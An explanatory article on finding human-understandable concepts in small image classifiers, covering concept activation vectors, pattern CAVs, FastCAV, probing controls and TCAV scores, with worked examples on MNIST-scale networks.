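# Finding human-understandable concepts inside small image classifiers

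## What does it mean for an image classifier to contain a concept?

An image classifier is a program that names the category a picture belongs to, such as a handwritten 8 or a zebra. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the picture into a series of lists of numbers before choosing a category. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until it chooses the right categories. The way the lists encode the picture is a by-product of this process, and no programmer decides what the numbers stand for. In concept analysis, a branch of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), researchers search those lists for something that corresponds to a property people have a word for, such as stripes, redness, or a closed loop of ink.

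The practical reason to look for concepts in a classifier is to inspect how it works. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, starts from safety and fairness rules that call for some access to a network's inner workings. A heatmap, the more familiar kind of explanation, marks the pixels that mattered for a decision about a single picture. A representation of *eye* inside a pedestrian detector would apply to every picture, so an engineer could check it against general knowledge, for instance that eyes usually belong to something that can move.

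### One digit's path through a small network

MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes from 0 to 9. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) trained a small network on MNIST for five epochs (passes through the training images). The network has few enough layers (successive steps of calculation) to follow one by one.

A picture of an 8 enters the classifier as 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so a grid produces a high number wherever the picture matches its pattern, perhaps an edge at a certain slant. A second convolutional layer does the same to the output of the first. A max pooling layer then keeps only the largest number in each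 small patch. A linear layer then computes 64 different weighted sums of everything it receives, and a last linear layer turns those 64 numbers into ten. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, two linear layers in a row could compute only what a single one could.

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one picture. If we use the 64 activations of Walker's hidden layer as coordinates, the picture of the 8 is a point in a 64-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. Every other MNIST image also has a point there, and a two-dimensional projection of these points shows the ten digits separated from one another.

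Two calculations on such lists, or vectors, are common in the field. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. It rises when two vectors point in more similar directions, but also when either one gets longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 5 and 1, which gives 0.6. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

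The output layer receives a vector h of 64 numbers and uses a dot product to score each digit. For the digit 8, it has a weight vector w₈ and a constant b₈, and it computes w₈ · h + b₈. This raw score is the logit for 8. The other nine digits have their own logits, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest one. A further formula can turn all ten logits into probabilities.

### Concepts and concept embeddings

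Schwalbe defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe, though in practice people must also be able to add it as a label to images or patches of images. A concept may describe the whole scene (*rainy*), an object (*person*), a part (*head*), a texture (*striped*), a material or a colour. The probe set contains images with the concept and images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) used 200 of each per concept in *Concept Activation Regions*.

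The next step is to run the probe set through the network, record the activations of one chosen layer, and fit what Schwalbe calls a concept model, which predicts the label from the activations. The concept model has to be simple, and is usually a linear classifier. A complicated model would itself need explaining, and it could learn to compute the concept from activations that barely encode it. The fit produces a vector or region of latent space that represents the concept, called the concept embedding. (Schwalbe uses this term for the concept and its vector or subspace together.) An embedding that is a single direction is a concept vector, and the best-known kind, the concept activation vector or CAV, comes from a linear classifier.

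According to Schwalbe, concept analysis examines whether a latent space holds information about a concept, how well it encodes that information, how it does so, and what properties the encoding has. For example, if a concept model can use Walker's 64-number layer to tell looped digits from others on fresh images, the layer holds information about *loop*, and the model's accuracy roughly measures how well the layer encodes it. The concept's embedding, for instance a vector of 64 numbers, shows how the layer encodes it. Comparing this vector with the embeddings of other concepts shows its properties. We might expect the loop vector to have a higher cosine similarity to a vector for *curve* than to one for *straight line*, if concepts with similar meanings are close together in latent space.

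Concept embedding models differ from post-hoc concept analysis, which starts from a finished network trained only on category labels and leaves it unchanged. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that needs concept labels during training. For each image and concept, the network computes one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, then blends them according to the estimated probability that the concept is present. The network predicts the category from these blends, and a person who notices a wrong probability estimate can correct it.

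### Why a digit differs from a loop

The digit 8 and a loop both fit Schwalbe's definition of a concept, but only the digit is also a labelled class in MNIST. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, calls a concept emergent if a network learns it in training although it matches none of the labelled classes. Schwalbe is also mainly interested in such concepts, since the classes can already be read from the network's output.

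For MNIST, Crabbé and van der Schaar chose four concepts that are not themselves classes: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. They assigned these concepts by digit, so their *loop* is strictly a group of five classes (0, 2, 6, 8 and 9). Even a 2 written with a plain corner at the bottom counts as having a loop.

The distinction matters because of linear separability. Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can keep them apart: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in 64. The output layer prefers 8 to 3 when w₈ · h + b₈ exceeds w₃ · h + b₃, or, after rearrangement, when

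(w₈ − w₃) · h + (b₈ − b₃) > 0.

Setting the left side to zero gives the equation of a hyperplane. No later step can bend this boundary, so a network that classifies well must already have put its 8s and 3s on opposite sides of a hyperplane in the last hidden layer. Training penalizes every mistake, which pushes that layer towards this arrangement.

The guarantee covers only pairs of classes. If three classes lie in a row, a flat boundary can separate any two of them, but none can separate the middle class from both of the others at once. Walker therefore uses relative concept vectors, which point from one digit to another, and explains that the aim is linear separability.

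The output layer does not guarantee that a single direction will capture a concept that is not a class. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with lions, tigers, cows and zebras. If the four animals sit at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any animal from any other, so the classifier can work perfectly. But no straight line puts both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. Stripes would then occupy separate clusters that no single direction would capture.

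How often this happens depends partly on how long training lasts. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three standard types of network on seven image collections, including MNIST, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer activations of each class converged towards their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles that geometry allows. For ten classes, this implies a cosine similarity of −1/9 between any two class means.

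In that limit, digits with loops would be linearly separable from the rest after all. If we scale the class means to length 1, the sum of the means for 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 is a vector that separates them. The mean for 8 has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/9 with each of the other four, so its dot product with the sum is 5/9. The mean for 3 has a dot product of −1/9 with each of the five, for a total of −5/9. But the same method gives a vector for the odd digits, the digits below 5, or any other division of the ten, so we learn nothing about loops in particular from its success.

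Small networks may be far from this limit. Walker trained for five epochs, while Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 on the smaller datasets. The arrangement also needs at least nine dimensions, but the last hidden layer in Crabbé and van der Schaar's MNIST network has only five.

Complete collapse would erase any property that varies within a class, such as the thickness of the pen stroke, because all 8s would share one point. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that some differences within a class survive the apparent collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels alone. Clustering the activations recovered the original ten classes. So a layer can keep information that is absent from the training labels, although the training objective does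 nothing to arrange it along a straight line.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Concept vectors rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the more general idea that networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. Most of the research on it concerns language models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

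The strong version of the hypothesis, that every property a network uses is a direction, is false as a general law. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the survey's counterexamples also include a study of MNIST digits in a large vision network. The weak version, that some properties are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one network, one layer, one property and one set of data, with a stated tolerance for error. For example, an afternoon's work could refute the claim that "loop is linearly represented in the 64-number layer of this network, on MNIST test images, with at most 5 per cent error".

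Walker treats linear separability as the usual content of the hypothesis. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) also require that changing a 2 into a 3, and nothing else, always moves the activations along the same vector, though not always equally far. Separability does not ensure this, since the 2s and 3s can lie on opposite sides of a boundary while the steps from one to the other point in many directions. Handwritten digits don't come in pairs that differ only in the digit, so Sonthalia and colleagues paired 2s and 3s to minimise the total distance between partners. In all 46 vision networks, they detected a consistent 2-to-3 direction within each kind of image (MNIST digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres). A direction from one kind detectably carried over to another in only 46.9 per cent of the comparisons. A vector for *three* computed from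 MNIST may therefore bear little relation to how a network represents three raised fingers.

A linear representation need not be one-dimensional. Chris Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a representation is linear if the vectors of properties that occur together add up and a more intense property has a longer vector. A property that takes up several dimensions can meet both conditions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, so evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another.

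A direction generally draws on many units at once, where a unit is one of the 64 numbers, so the hypothesis doesn't place a concept in a single unit either. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviewed the evidence that individual units stand for human concepts and judged it very weak, because such units often respond only faintly to their supposed concept and removing them does not have the expected effect.

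### Reading out, using and meaning

Saying that a network contains the concept *loop* can mean that someone can read the concept out of the activations, that the network uses it, or that the vector labelled *loop* represents loops and nothing else, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The easiest thing to show is that a concept can be read out of a layer's activations. It is enough for a concept model to predict loops, for example, on images outside the probe set. But the classifier's ten logits may not depend on what the concept model found. A layer could encode stroke thickness clearly even if the output layer did not use it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a concept model may detect only a correlation between activation and concept. To show that the classifier uses the concept, an experimenter has to change the activations and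 check whether the answer changes. Freiesleben includes both requirements in his definition of representation: part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering that part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction.

A vector can pass both tests and still carry the wrong label, because people define the concept by example and, as Räz points out, examples leave its meaning open. Where a person sees an aeroplane, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The same problem arises in Crabbé and van der Schaar's MNIST concepts, which assign *vertical line* to 1, 4 and 7, and *curvature* to every other digit. A classifier that learns to detect vertical lines from these labels also learns to detect missing curvature. Anthropic distinguishes a detector's specificity (how likely the concept is to be present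 when the detector responds) from its sensitivity (how likely the detector is to respond when the concept is present). With these labels, the vertical-line vector could score perfectly on both, and nobody would know whether it follows vertical lines or missing curvature.

Such doubts are easier to investigate in small classifiers. These take little compute to retrain, so researchers can check whether a result holds under different settings. Papyan and colleagues trained 75 networks on each of their six smaller collections, but only 30 on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs. The concepts are also simple enough to check by eye, and the link between class and concept is known beforehand. This allowed Crabbé and van der Schaar to compare a method's scores with the true share of each digit's images that have the concept. With synthetic pictures, the experimenter can also decide which properties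 occur together, and Räz recommends them as a partial remedy for the ambiguity of examples. To find out what the vertical-line vector corresponds to, one could draw shapes that have both a curve and an upright stroke, and others that have neither.

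## How is the vector for a chosen concept computed?

Several short formulas turn a layer's recorded activations into a concept vector. They can produce quite different vectors for the same images, because some give the direction that best detects the concept and others give the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

### The recipe

For the concept *loop* in Walker's small MNIST network, the work has four steps:

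1. Collect images of digits with and without a loop, and put some of each aside.
2. Run the rest through the network and record the activations of one layer, such as the 64-number hidden layer.
3. Fit a vector to the two groups of activations.
4. Use the vector to predict which of the images put aside have a loop.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CAV and tried it on large classifiers of photographs. The concepts did not have to come from the network's classes or training data. For *striped*, a researcher can gather photos of striped objects and use random photos as the images without the concept. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images per concept, found with a search engine.

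The activations of a linear layer are a list of numbers. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights, called filters, and produces a grid of activations for each one. Kim and colleagues flatten the activation grids into one list, with an entry for every filter at every position. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used photograph classifier, the list has 100,352 entries.

The test on fresh images matters because the images used for fitting are easy to separate. In 64 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 65 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special way. With 100,352 dimensions and a hundred or so images, a perfect fit is almost guaranteed, even if the labels are random. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images also produces a vector. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted each vector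 on 60 of the 120 available images of a texture and 60 random photos, and drew their test images from the remainder.

Sorting other pictures by their cosine similarity to the vector helps check whether it matches the intended property. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for *CEO*, the three most similar were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the *CEO* photos.

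### Difference of means, CAV and relative CAV

The simplest formula for step 3 is the difference of means:

v = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ is the average activation vector of the images with the concept, and m₋ is the average for those without it. If a unit averages 2.0 on looped digits and 0.5 on the others, its entry in v is 1.5. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to image segments that show a single concept, such as a bird's beak, and computes m₋ from segments that show other concepts.

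The linear classifier behind a CAV gives each activation vector h a score w · h + b and predicts that the concept is present if the score is above zero. Any two points on the boundary, where the score is zero, have the same dot product with w, so w is at right angles to every line within the boundary. In other words, w is the boundary's normal. Kim and colleagues define the CAV as this normal, pointing to the side with the concept. Scaled to length 1, it is

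v = w / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Several training methods produce a suitable w. The usual choice is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Label the images tᵢ = +1 if they have the concept and tᵢ = −1 if they don't. The SVM charges each image a penalty of

max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · hᵢ + b)),

which is zero only if the image is on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size. Training minimises the average penalty plus λ‖w‖, where the researcher chooses the number λ. This second term, called regularisation, discourages large weights. If a flat boundary can separate the two groups completely, the strictest kind of SVM picks the boundary with the widest empty strip around it, and is called a maximum-margin classifier. Logistic regression and ridge regression also give a w, but their penalties differ, and so do the resulting CAVs.

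A relative CAV is computed with images of a second concept in place of images that lack the first. Training a classifier to separate activations for concept C from activations for concept D gives a vector that points from D to C. The dot product of an image's activations with this vector indicates which concept the image resembles more. Kim and colleagues suggest relative CAVs for related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to point in similar directions. They also train one concept against several, for example stripes against a mixture of dots and meshes.

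The difference of means also has a relative version. The vector from digit 8 to digit 0 is m₀ − m₈, the average for the 0s minus the average for the 8s. Subtracting the ordinary vectors for the two digits gives the same result if both were computed against the same set of other images, because that set's average, m₋, cancels: (m₀ − m₋) − (m₈ − m₋) = m₀ − m₈. This rule doesn't hold for CAVs, because each comes from a classifier with its own boundary. Walker's concept boundary vectors are also relative, but they are fitted only to the nearest pairs of activations from two concepts.

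### One weight per filter

A CAV for a flattened convolutional layer has a separate weight for each filter at each position. The loop at the top of a 9 and the loop at the bottom of a 6 therefore involve different weights, even if the same filter responds to both. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) instead gave each filter a single weight and applied it at every position, so their method also shows where the concept appears in the image.

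Their method first decides where each filter counts as active. Filter k has a threshold Tₖ, set so that only 0.5 per cent of its activations across all the probe images are higher. At position p, the score for the concept is

s(p) = w₁[A₁(p) > T₁] + w₂[A₂(p) > T₂] + … + w_K[A_K(p) > T_K],

where Aₖ(p) is the activation of filter k at that position and each bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Positions with a score above zero form a mask, a map of the concept's location. Training adjusts the weights until the masks match outlines that people have drawn, and the finished list of weights is the concept vector. To decide only whether a concept appears anywhere in the picture, Fong and Vedaldi average each filter's activations over all positions and fit a linear classifier to the averages.

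They used the method to test whether single filters represent concepts. They mainly tested AlexNet, an early photograph classifier with five convolutional layers. Their probe images covered 682 concepts marked with outlines and 1,189 labelled for the whole image. For each concept, they compared the weighted combination with the best single filter on images outside the training set. In the first layer, the combination matched or beat the single filter at drawing masks for 91.6 per cent of concepts, and at recognising the concept for 87.8 per cent. In the fifth layer, the figures were 75.7 and 88.1 per cent. Even for colours, which one might expect a single filter to handle, combinations scored up to four times as high.

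The number of filters needed depended on the concept. Masks for materials and object parts were best with 8 filters, those for whole objects with 16 and those for colours with 128. Recognition of most kinds of concept stopped improving by about 50 filters.

Combinations of filters did worse than single filters mainly when there were few training examples. Of the 133 concepts that a single fifth-layer filter recognised better, 103 had no more than 20 training images. With so few images, the extra weights in a combination can fit accidental features of those images. Concepts also shared filters. About 15 per cent of first-layer filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 of the 682 outlined concepts. Some sharing was inevitable, since there were 10.7 of these concepts per first-layer filter.

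### Why a good detector can point the wrong way

The entries of a CAV do not always indicate which units respond to the concept, as an example with two units and four images shows.

Two images without the concept have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding the concept to these images, and changing nothing else, gives (2, 1) and (0, −1). In both cases, the first unit's activation rises by 1 and the second's stays the same, a shift of (1, 0). The average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, so the difference of means is exactly this shift.

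But this vector is a poor detector. Its dot product with an image's activations is the value of the first unit, which is −1 and 1 for the two images without the concept and 0 and 2 for the two with it. These values alternate between the groups, so no threshold separates them. The maximum-margin classifier has a weight vector in the direction (1, −1), which amounts to subtracting the second unit from the first. The result is 0 for both images without the concept and 1 for both images with it, so a threshold of one half classifies all four correctly.

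The cosine similarity between (1, 0) and (1, −1) is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the vectors are 45 degrees apart. They differ because a second property, perhaps the thickness of the pen stroke, raises or lowers both units together, which makes the first unit an unreliable sign of the concept. The second unit responds only to thickness, so subtracting it cancels the effect of thickness and leaves the effect of the concept. The concept has no effect on the second unit, even though that unit's weight is −1. Trying to add the concept by moving the activations along (1, −1) would therefore change a unit that the concept leaves unchanged.

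### Pattern CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this happens in real networks and that many uses of concept vectors call for the shift. They draw on brain-imaging research, where the weights of a linear classifier likewise mix the signal of interest with unrelated variation, which they call distractors. Their alternative, the pattern CAV, reverses the direction of prediction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, it predicts each unit's activation from the label:

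v = cov(h, t) / var(t) = (1 / nσ²) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄)

Here n is the number of images, h̄ and t̄ are the averages of the activations and the labels, and σ² is the variance of the labels. Each entry of v is the slope of the best-fit line for one unit, which is how much the unit's activation rises along that line when the label rises by 1.

In the four-image example, with labels 0 and 1, the average label is 1/2 and its variance is 1/4. The first unit has an average of 1/2 and a covariance with the label of 1/4, so its entry is 1/4 divided by 1/4, or 1. The second unit has a covariance of 0, so its entry is 0. The pattern CAV is therefore (1, 0), the same as the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues prove that the two are always equal for labels of 0 and 1. Labels of −1 and +1 halve the vector's length but don't change its direction. A pattern CAV therefore involves no classifier, and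 for yes-or-no labels it is the difference of means with a new justification.

Part of the justification is that rescaling a unit can turn the classifier's direction away from the shift that the concept causes. Suppose we multiply the first unit's activations by 10. The shift and the pattern CAV both become (10, 0). The maximum-margin classifier's direction becomes (1, −10), because cancelling the effect of thickness on the first unit now takes ten times as much of the second. This direction is 84 degrees from the shift, even though the concept now has a larger effect on the activations. Pahde and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression without regularisation, where multiplying a unit by a factor divides its weight by that factor. Rescaling all units to a common range before training reduces the problem, but they note that researchers often skip this step.

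As the probe set grows, noise unrelated to the label averages out of a pattern CAV, but properties correlated with the concept remain. For example, if the looped digits in a probe set also have thicker strokes, the difference of means includes the effect of thickness.

Pahde and colleagues measured the true shift in real networks by editing pictures. They stamped a time onto photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the body parts of computer-drawn birds, then subtracted the activations without the concept from those with it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another photograph classifier, the pattern CAV had a higher cosine similarity to these shifts than the SVM's CAV, while the SVM was better at telling the two groups apart. This is what one would expect from the four images. However, the test favours the pattern CAV, because the average of the measured shifts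 is itself a difference of means over matched pairs.

The same researchers also tried to correct a faulty network, which provides more independent evidence. They trained VGG16 to recognise skin conditions from pictures in which 1 per cent of the melanomas carried a timestamp. The network learned to rely on the stamp, and its accuracy was 82 per cent on clean test pictures but only 28 per cent when every picture was stamped. They then trained it further, penalising it if its output depended on movement along the concept vector for *timestamp*. Accuracy on stamped pictures rose to 36 per cent with the SVM's vector and to 69 per cent with the pattern CAV, though with the pattern CAV accuracy on clean pictures fell to 80 per cent. In the other three networks compared, the pattern CAV beat the best classifier-based vector by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

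*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026), which calls the same vector a signal CAV, measured how much TCAV scores vary across repeated calculations. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose logit rises after a small step along the concept vector. Signal CAVs gave less variable scores than SVMs in 10 of 12 combinations of network and image collection. Both exceptions involved a collection of synthetic geometric shapes, where the difference was small.

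Repeatable results can still be wrong. Aslam and colleagues also compared the scores from different layers of the same network. In 9 of 15 cases on ImageNet, the scores agreed better with SVMs than with the difference of means, and they suspect that the difference of means gives a worse vector on that dataset. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend a classifier for tasks that depend on deciding whether a concept is present.

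### FastCAV

Schmalwasser and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula from a different problem, the time that it takes to train classifiers on very long lists of activations. FastCAV starts from the average μ of all the activations in the probe set, with and without the concept, and points from there to the average of the concept images:

v = (m₊ − μ) / ‖m₊ − μ‖

The FastCAV vector, m₊ − μ, always points in the same direction as the difference of means, m₊ − m₋, because μ lies on the line between m₋ and m₊. If the two groups have equal numbers of images, μ is the midpoint and the FastCAV vector is half the difference of means. FastCAV predicts that the concept is present if v · (h − μ) is above zero, so the decision boundary passes through μ.

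The link to linear classifiers runs through Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method whose weight vector is

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋).

The matrix Σ records how the units vary together within each group, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for that variation. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the groups are equal in size and that each follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. If the spread is the same in every direction, Σ⁻¹ changes only the vector's length, so Fisher's method and FastCAV give the same direction.

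An SVM's boundary depends only on its support vectors, which are the points at the edge of the empty strip or on the wrong side of that edge. An older result shows that Fisher's method, applied to those points alone, gives the SVM's solution. In spaces with far more dimensions than images, most of the images are support vectors, so using only them is not very different from using every image. In ResNet50's last convolutional layer, 77 per cent of the concept images and 98 per cent of the random ones were support vectors.

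The FastCAV paper acknowledges that these are strong assumptions. The four-image example violates the assumption of equal spread, because all the variation within each group lies along the diagonal (1, 1). FastCAV would classify only two of those four images correctly, no better than guessing.

FastCAV usually lost little accuracy in tests on real networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with SVMs on large photograph classifiers, using textures as concepts. FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at best. Its average accuracy on fresh images was within 3 percentage points of the SVM's in every network and slightly higher in all but one. For individual vectors, FastCAV was more accurate in 43.6 per cent of cases, the SVM was more accurate in 36.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. The two methods differed by more than 25 points in 2.8 per cent of cases. In one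 layer of a vision transformer (a network without convolutional layers), the SVM reached 95 per cent for a concept on which FastCAV reached 55 per cent. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such cases to the four-image problem, where the two averages lie close together compared with the spread of the groups.

The two methods produced similar but not interchangeable vectors. Their cosine similarity, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. That is close, since two random directions in these spaces are almost always roughly perpendicular, but the vectors could still differ meaningfully in what they respond to.

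Another comparison suggests that FastCAV does well partly because the probe sets are so small. Fisher's full method, which unlike FastCAV corrects for variation within the groups, was less accurate in seven of eight networks. It has to estimate how 100,000 or more units vary together from about a hundred images, and a poor estimate can make the result worse than no correction would. The estimate is easier in small networks. A few hundred digits can give a fair picture of how Walker's 64 units vary together, so a classifier should have more to gain there, and the time FastCAV saves hardly matters with lists of 64 numbers.

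### Choices that change the vector

Each concept vector is computed for a single layer, and other layers of the same network may encode the concept better or worse. Simple properties such as colours and edges tend to be easiest to find in early layers and objects in later ones, but individual concepts differ a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how well ResNet50 learned them during training. The texture *wave* ranked first in the earliest of the network's four blocks of layers and 32nd in the last, while *lined* stayed near the top throughout.

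The choice of images without the concept matters as much as the choice of images with it, because changing them changes m₋ and therefore the difference of means. In MNIST, a vector for *loop* fitted against only 1s and 7s would also pick up curvature, which those digits lack. Fitting against 3s and 5s as well would reduce this. Using random photos avoids having to choose the images deliberately, but a different random draw gives a different vector. When Schmalwasser and colleagues redrew the random photos 30 times, the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged across networks from 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV and from 0.22 to 0.45 for SVMs. Some of the SVMs' variation came from randomness in their training.

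Carefully chosen negative examples can lower accuracy. In a network for chest X-rays, the researchers replaced random images with images whose radiology reports stated that the finding was absent. They expected an improvement, but accuracy fell for all three methods they tested, perhaps because of how they had sampled the images.

Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used in some experiments. Pahde and colleagues found that as they removed concept images, pattern CAVs stayed closer to the true shift than classifier-based vectors did. Pattern CAVs were also more robust to wrong labels. An unlucky sample can still distort the result of any method. If we remove (0, −1) from the four-image example, the average of the images with the concept becomes (2, 1), and so does the difference of means, which now includes some of the effect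 of thickness. The maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary depends on the nearest points, happens to give the correct shift, (1, 0).

Regularisation affects only classifier-based vectors, and it can move them most of the way from the detector to the shift. Ridge regression shows this clearly. It picks w and b to minimise the sum of squared errors in predicting the labels (−1 and +1), plus λ‖w‖². For the original four images, the solution points in the direction

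(4 + λ, −4).

With λ = 0, the vector is the detector (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the shift. The angle falls to 27 degrees with λ = 4 and to 6 degrees with λ = 36. As λ grows, the penalty on large weights outweighs the benefit of cancelling thickness, and the vector approaches the difference of means. Choosing λ for the highest accuracy on new images gives a good detector, but not necessarily the vector closest to the shift.

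## Does the classifier use the concept or only encode it?

If a vector for *loop* correctly predicts which new images contain a loop, the layer encodes loops in some form. This doesn't show that training contributed to the encoding or that the classifier's logits depend on it.

### What pixels and untrained networks already reveal

A layer computes its activations from the output of earlier layers, so it cannot add information about the picture. Anything a linear classifier can detect in the activations was already in the pixels, though perhaps in a form that no linear classifier could use. To measure what the network contributes, we can fit the same classifier to the raw pixels and to the activations of an untrained network with the same layers but random weights.

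On MNIST, these controls are hard to beat. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the digit at each step of a network with two convolutional and two linear layers. A probe on the raw pixels got about 8 per cent of the test images wrong. In the untrained network, the error fell to about 2 per cent, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a ReLU produce thousands of nonlinear functions of the pixels, so a linear probe on these functions can draw a curved boundary in pixel space.

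A probe that recognises digits with 98 per cent accuracy is no evidence that the network has learned anything. The same is true of a probe for Crabbé and van der Schaar's *loop* concept, because they label each image as looped or not according to its digit. Looking up the label from a digit probe with 2 per cent error gives at most 2 per cent error on *loop*, although this takes ten weight vectors instead of one.

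Probes can also detect simple properties of synthetic pictures in layers with random weights. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Probes identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On one set of pictures, they identified shape and texture from that layer with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) reports a similar result for photographs: linear classifiers could detect from the raw input or an untrained network whether an ImageNet photo was unusually dark or bright.

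An untrained network is also a clear case of encoding without use. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) examined several networks before training, including two for MNIST. The networks' own answers were no better than chance, but a probe of their hidden layers did significantly better. The probe draws curved boundaries, so some of its success may come from the probe itself.

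Training can improve a network even when a probe fails the control. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that designs molecules. The probe score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without it. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had changed something that the probes could not detect.

### From a small step to a TCAV score

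To test whether a classifier uses a concept, Kim and colleagues move a picture's activations slightly along the concept vector and check whether the logit rises. Let h be the picture's activations in the chosen layer, v the CAV, scaled to length 1, and z(h) the logit for the class of interest, which the remaining layers compute from h. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is

S(h) = lim [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε, as ε approaches 0.

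This is a directional derivative, the slope of the logit in the direction v. The gradient ∇z(h) lists the logit's slope for each unit separately. A small step εv changes unit i by εvᵢ, which changes the logit by about εvᵢ times that unit's slope. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε gives

S(h) = ∇z(h) · v.

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S(h) is above zero. A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the logit for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that it hardly ever does. A score of 0.5 is neutral, because the step raises the logit for only half of the images.

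As an example, take a layer with two units whose activations pass through a ReLU before the output layer, so that

z(h) = 2 max(0, h₁) − max(0, h₂).

The concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has four images:

| Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. The gradient differs between images because the ReLU blocks a unit whenever its activation is negative. The score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, so 0.4 counts as much as 1.2, and zero counts the same as −0.8.

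Kim and colleagues mostly obtained the expected scores for large photograph classifiers, with *striped* mattering for zebras and *red* for fire engines. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The score for a kind of aneurysm was fairly high for grade 1, although doctors associate these aneurysms with a higher grade. The network often graded eyes with grade 1 disease as 2, and the score may help explain this error.

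### Is the score better than chance?

Any two sets of images produce a vector, and any vector produces a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole calculation, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the average score T with the neutral value:

t = (T − 0.5) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. A large positive or negative t is unlikely if the true average is 0.5. Testing several hypotheses makes a false alarm more likely, so they also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With two tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, *dotted* had a high score for zebras, and the test rejected it.

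The test is less strict than it looks because, with enough runs, even a tiny departure from 0.5 becomes significant. For example, an average score of 0.53 over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives t = 3.35, which is significant at about the 0.001 level. Adding runs doesn't show that the concept matters more than a meaningless set of images would.

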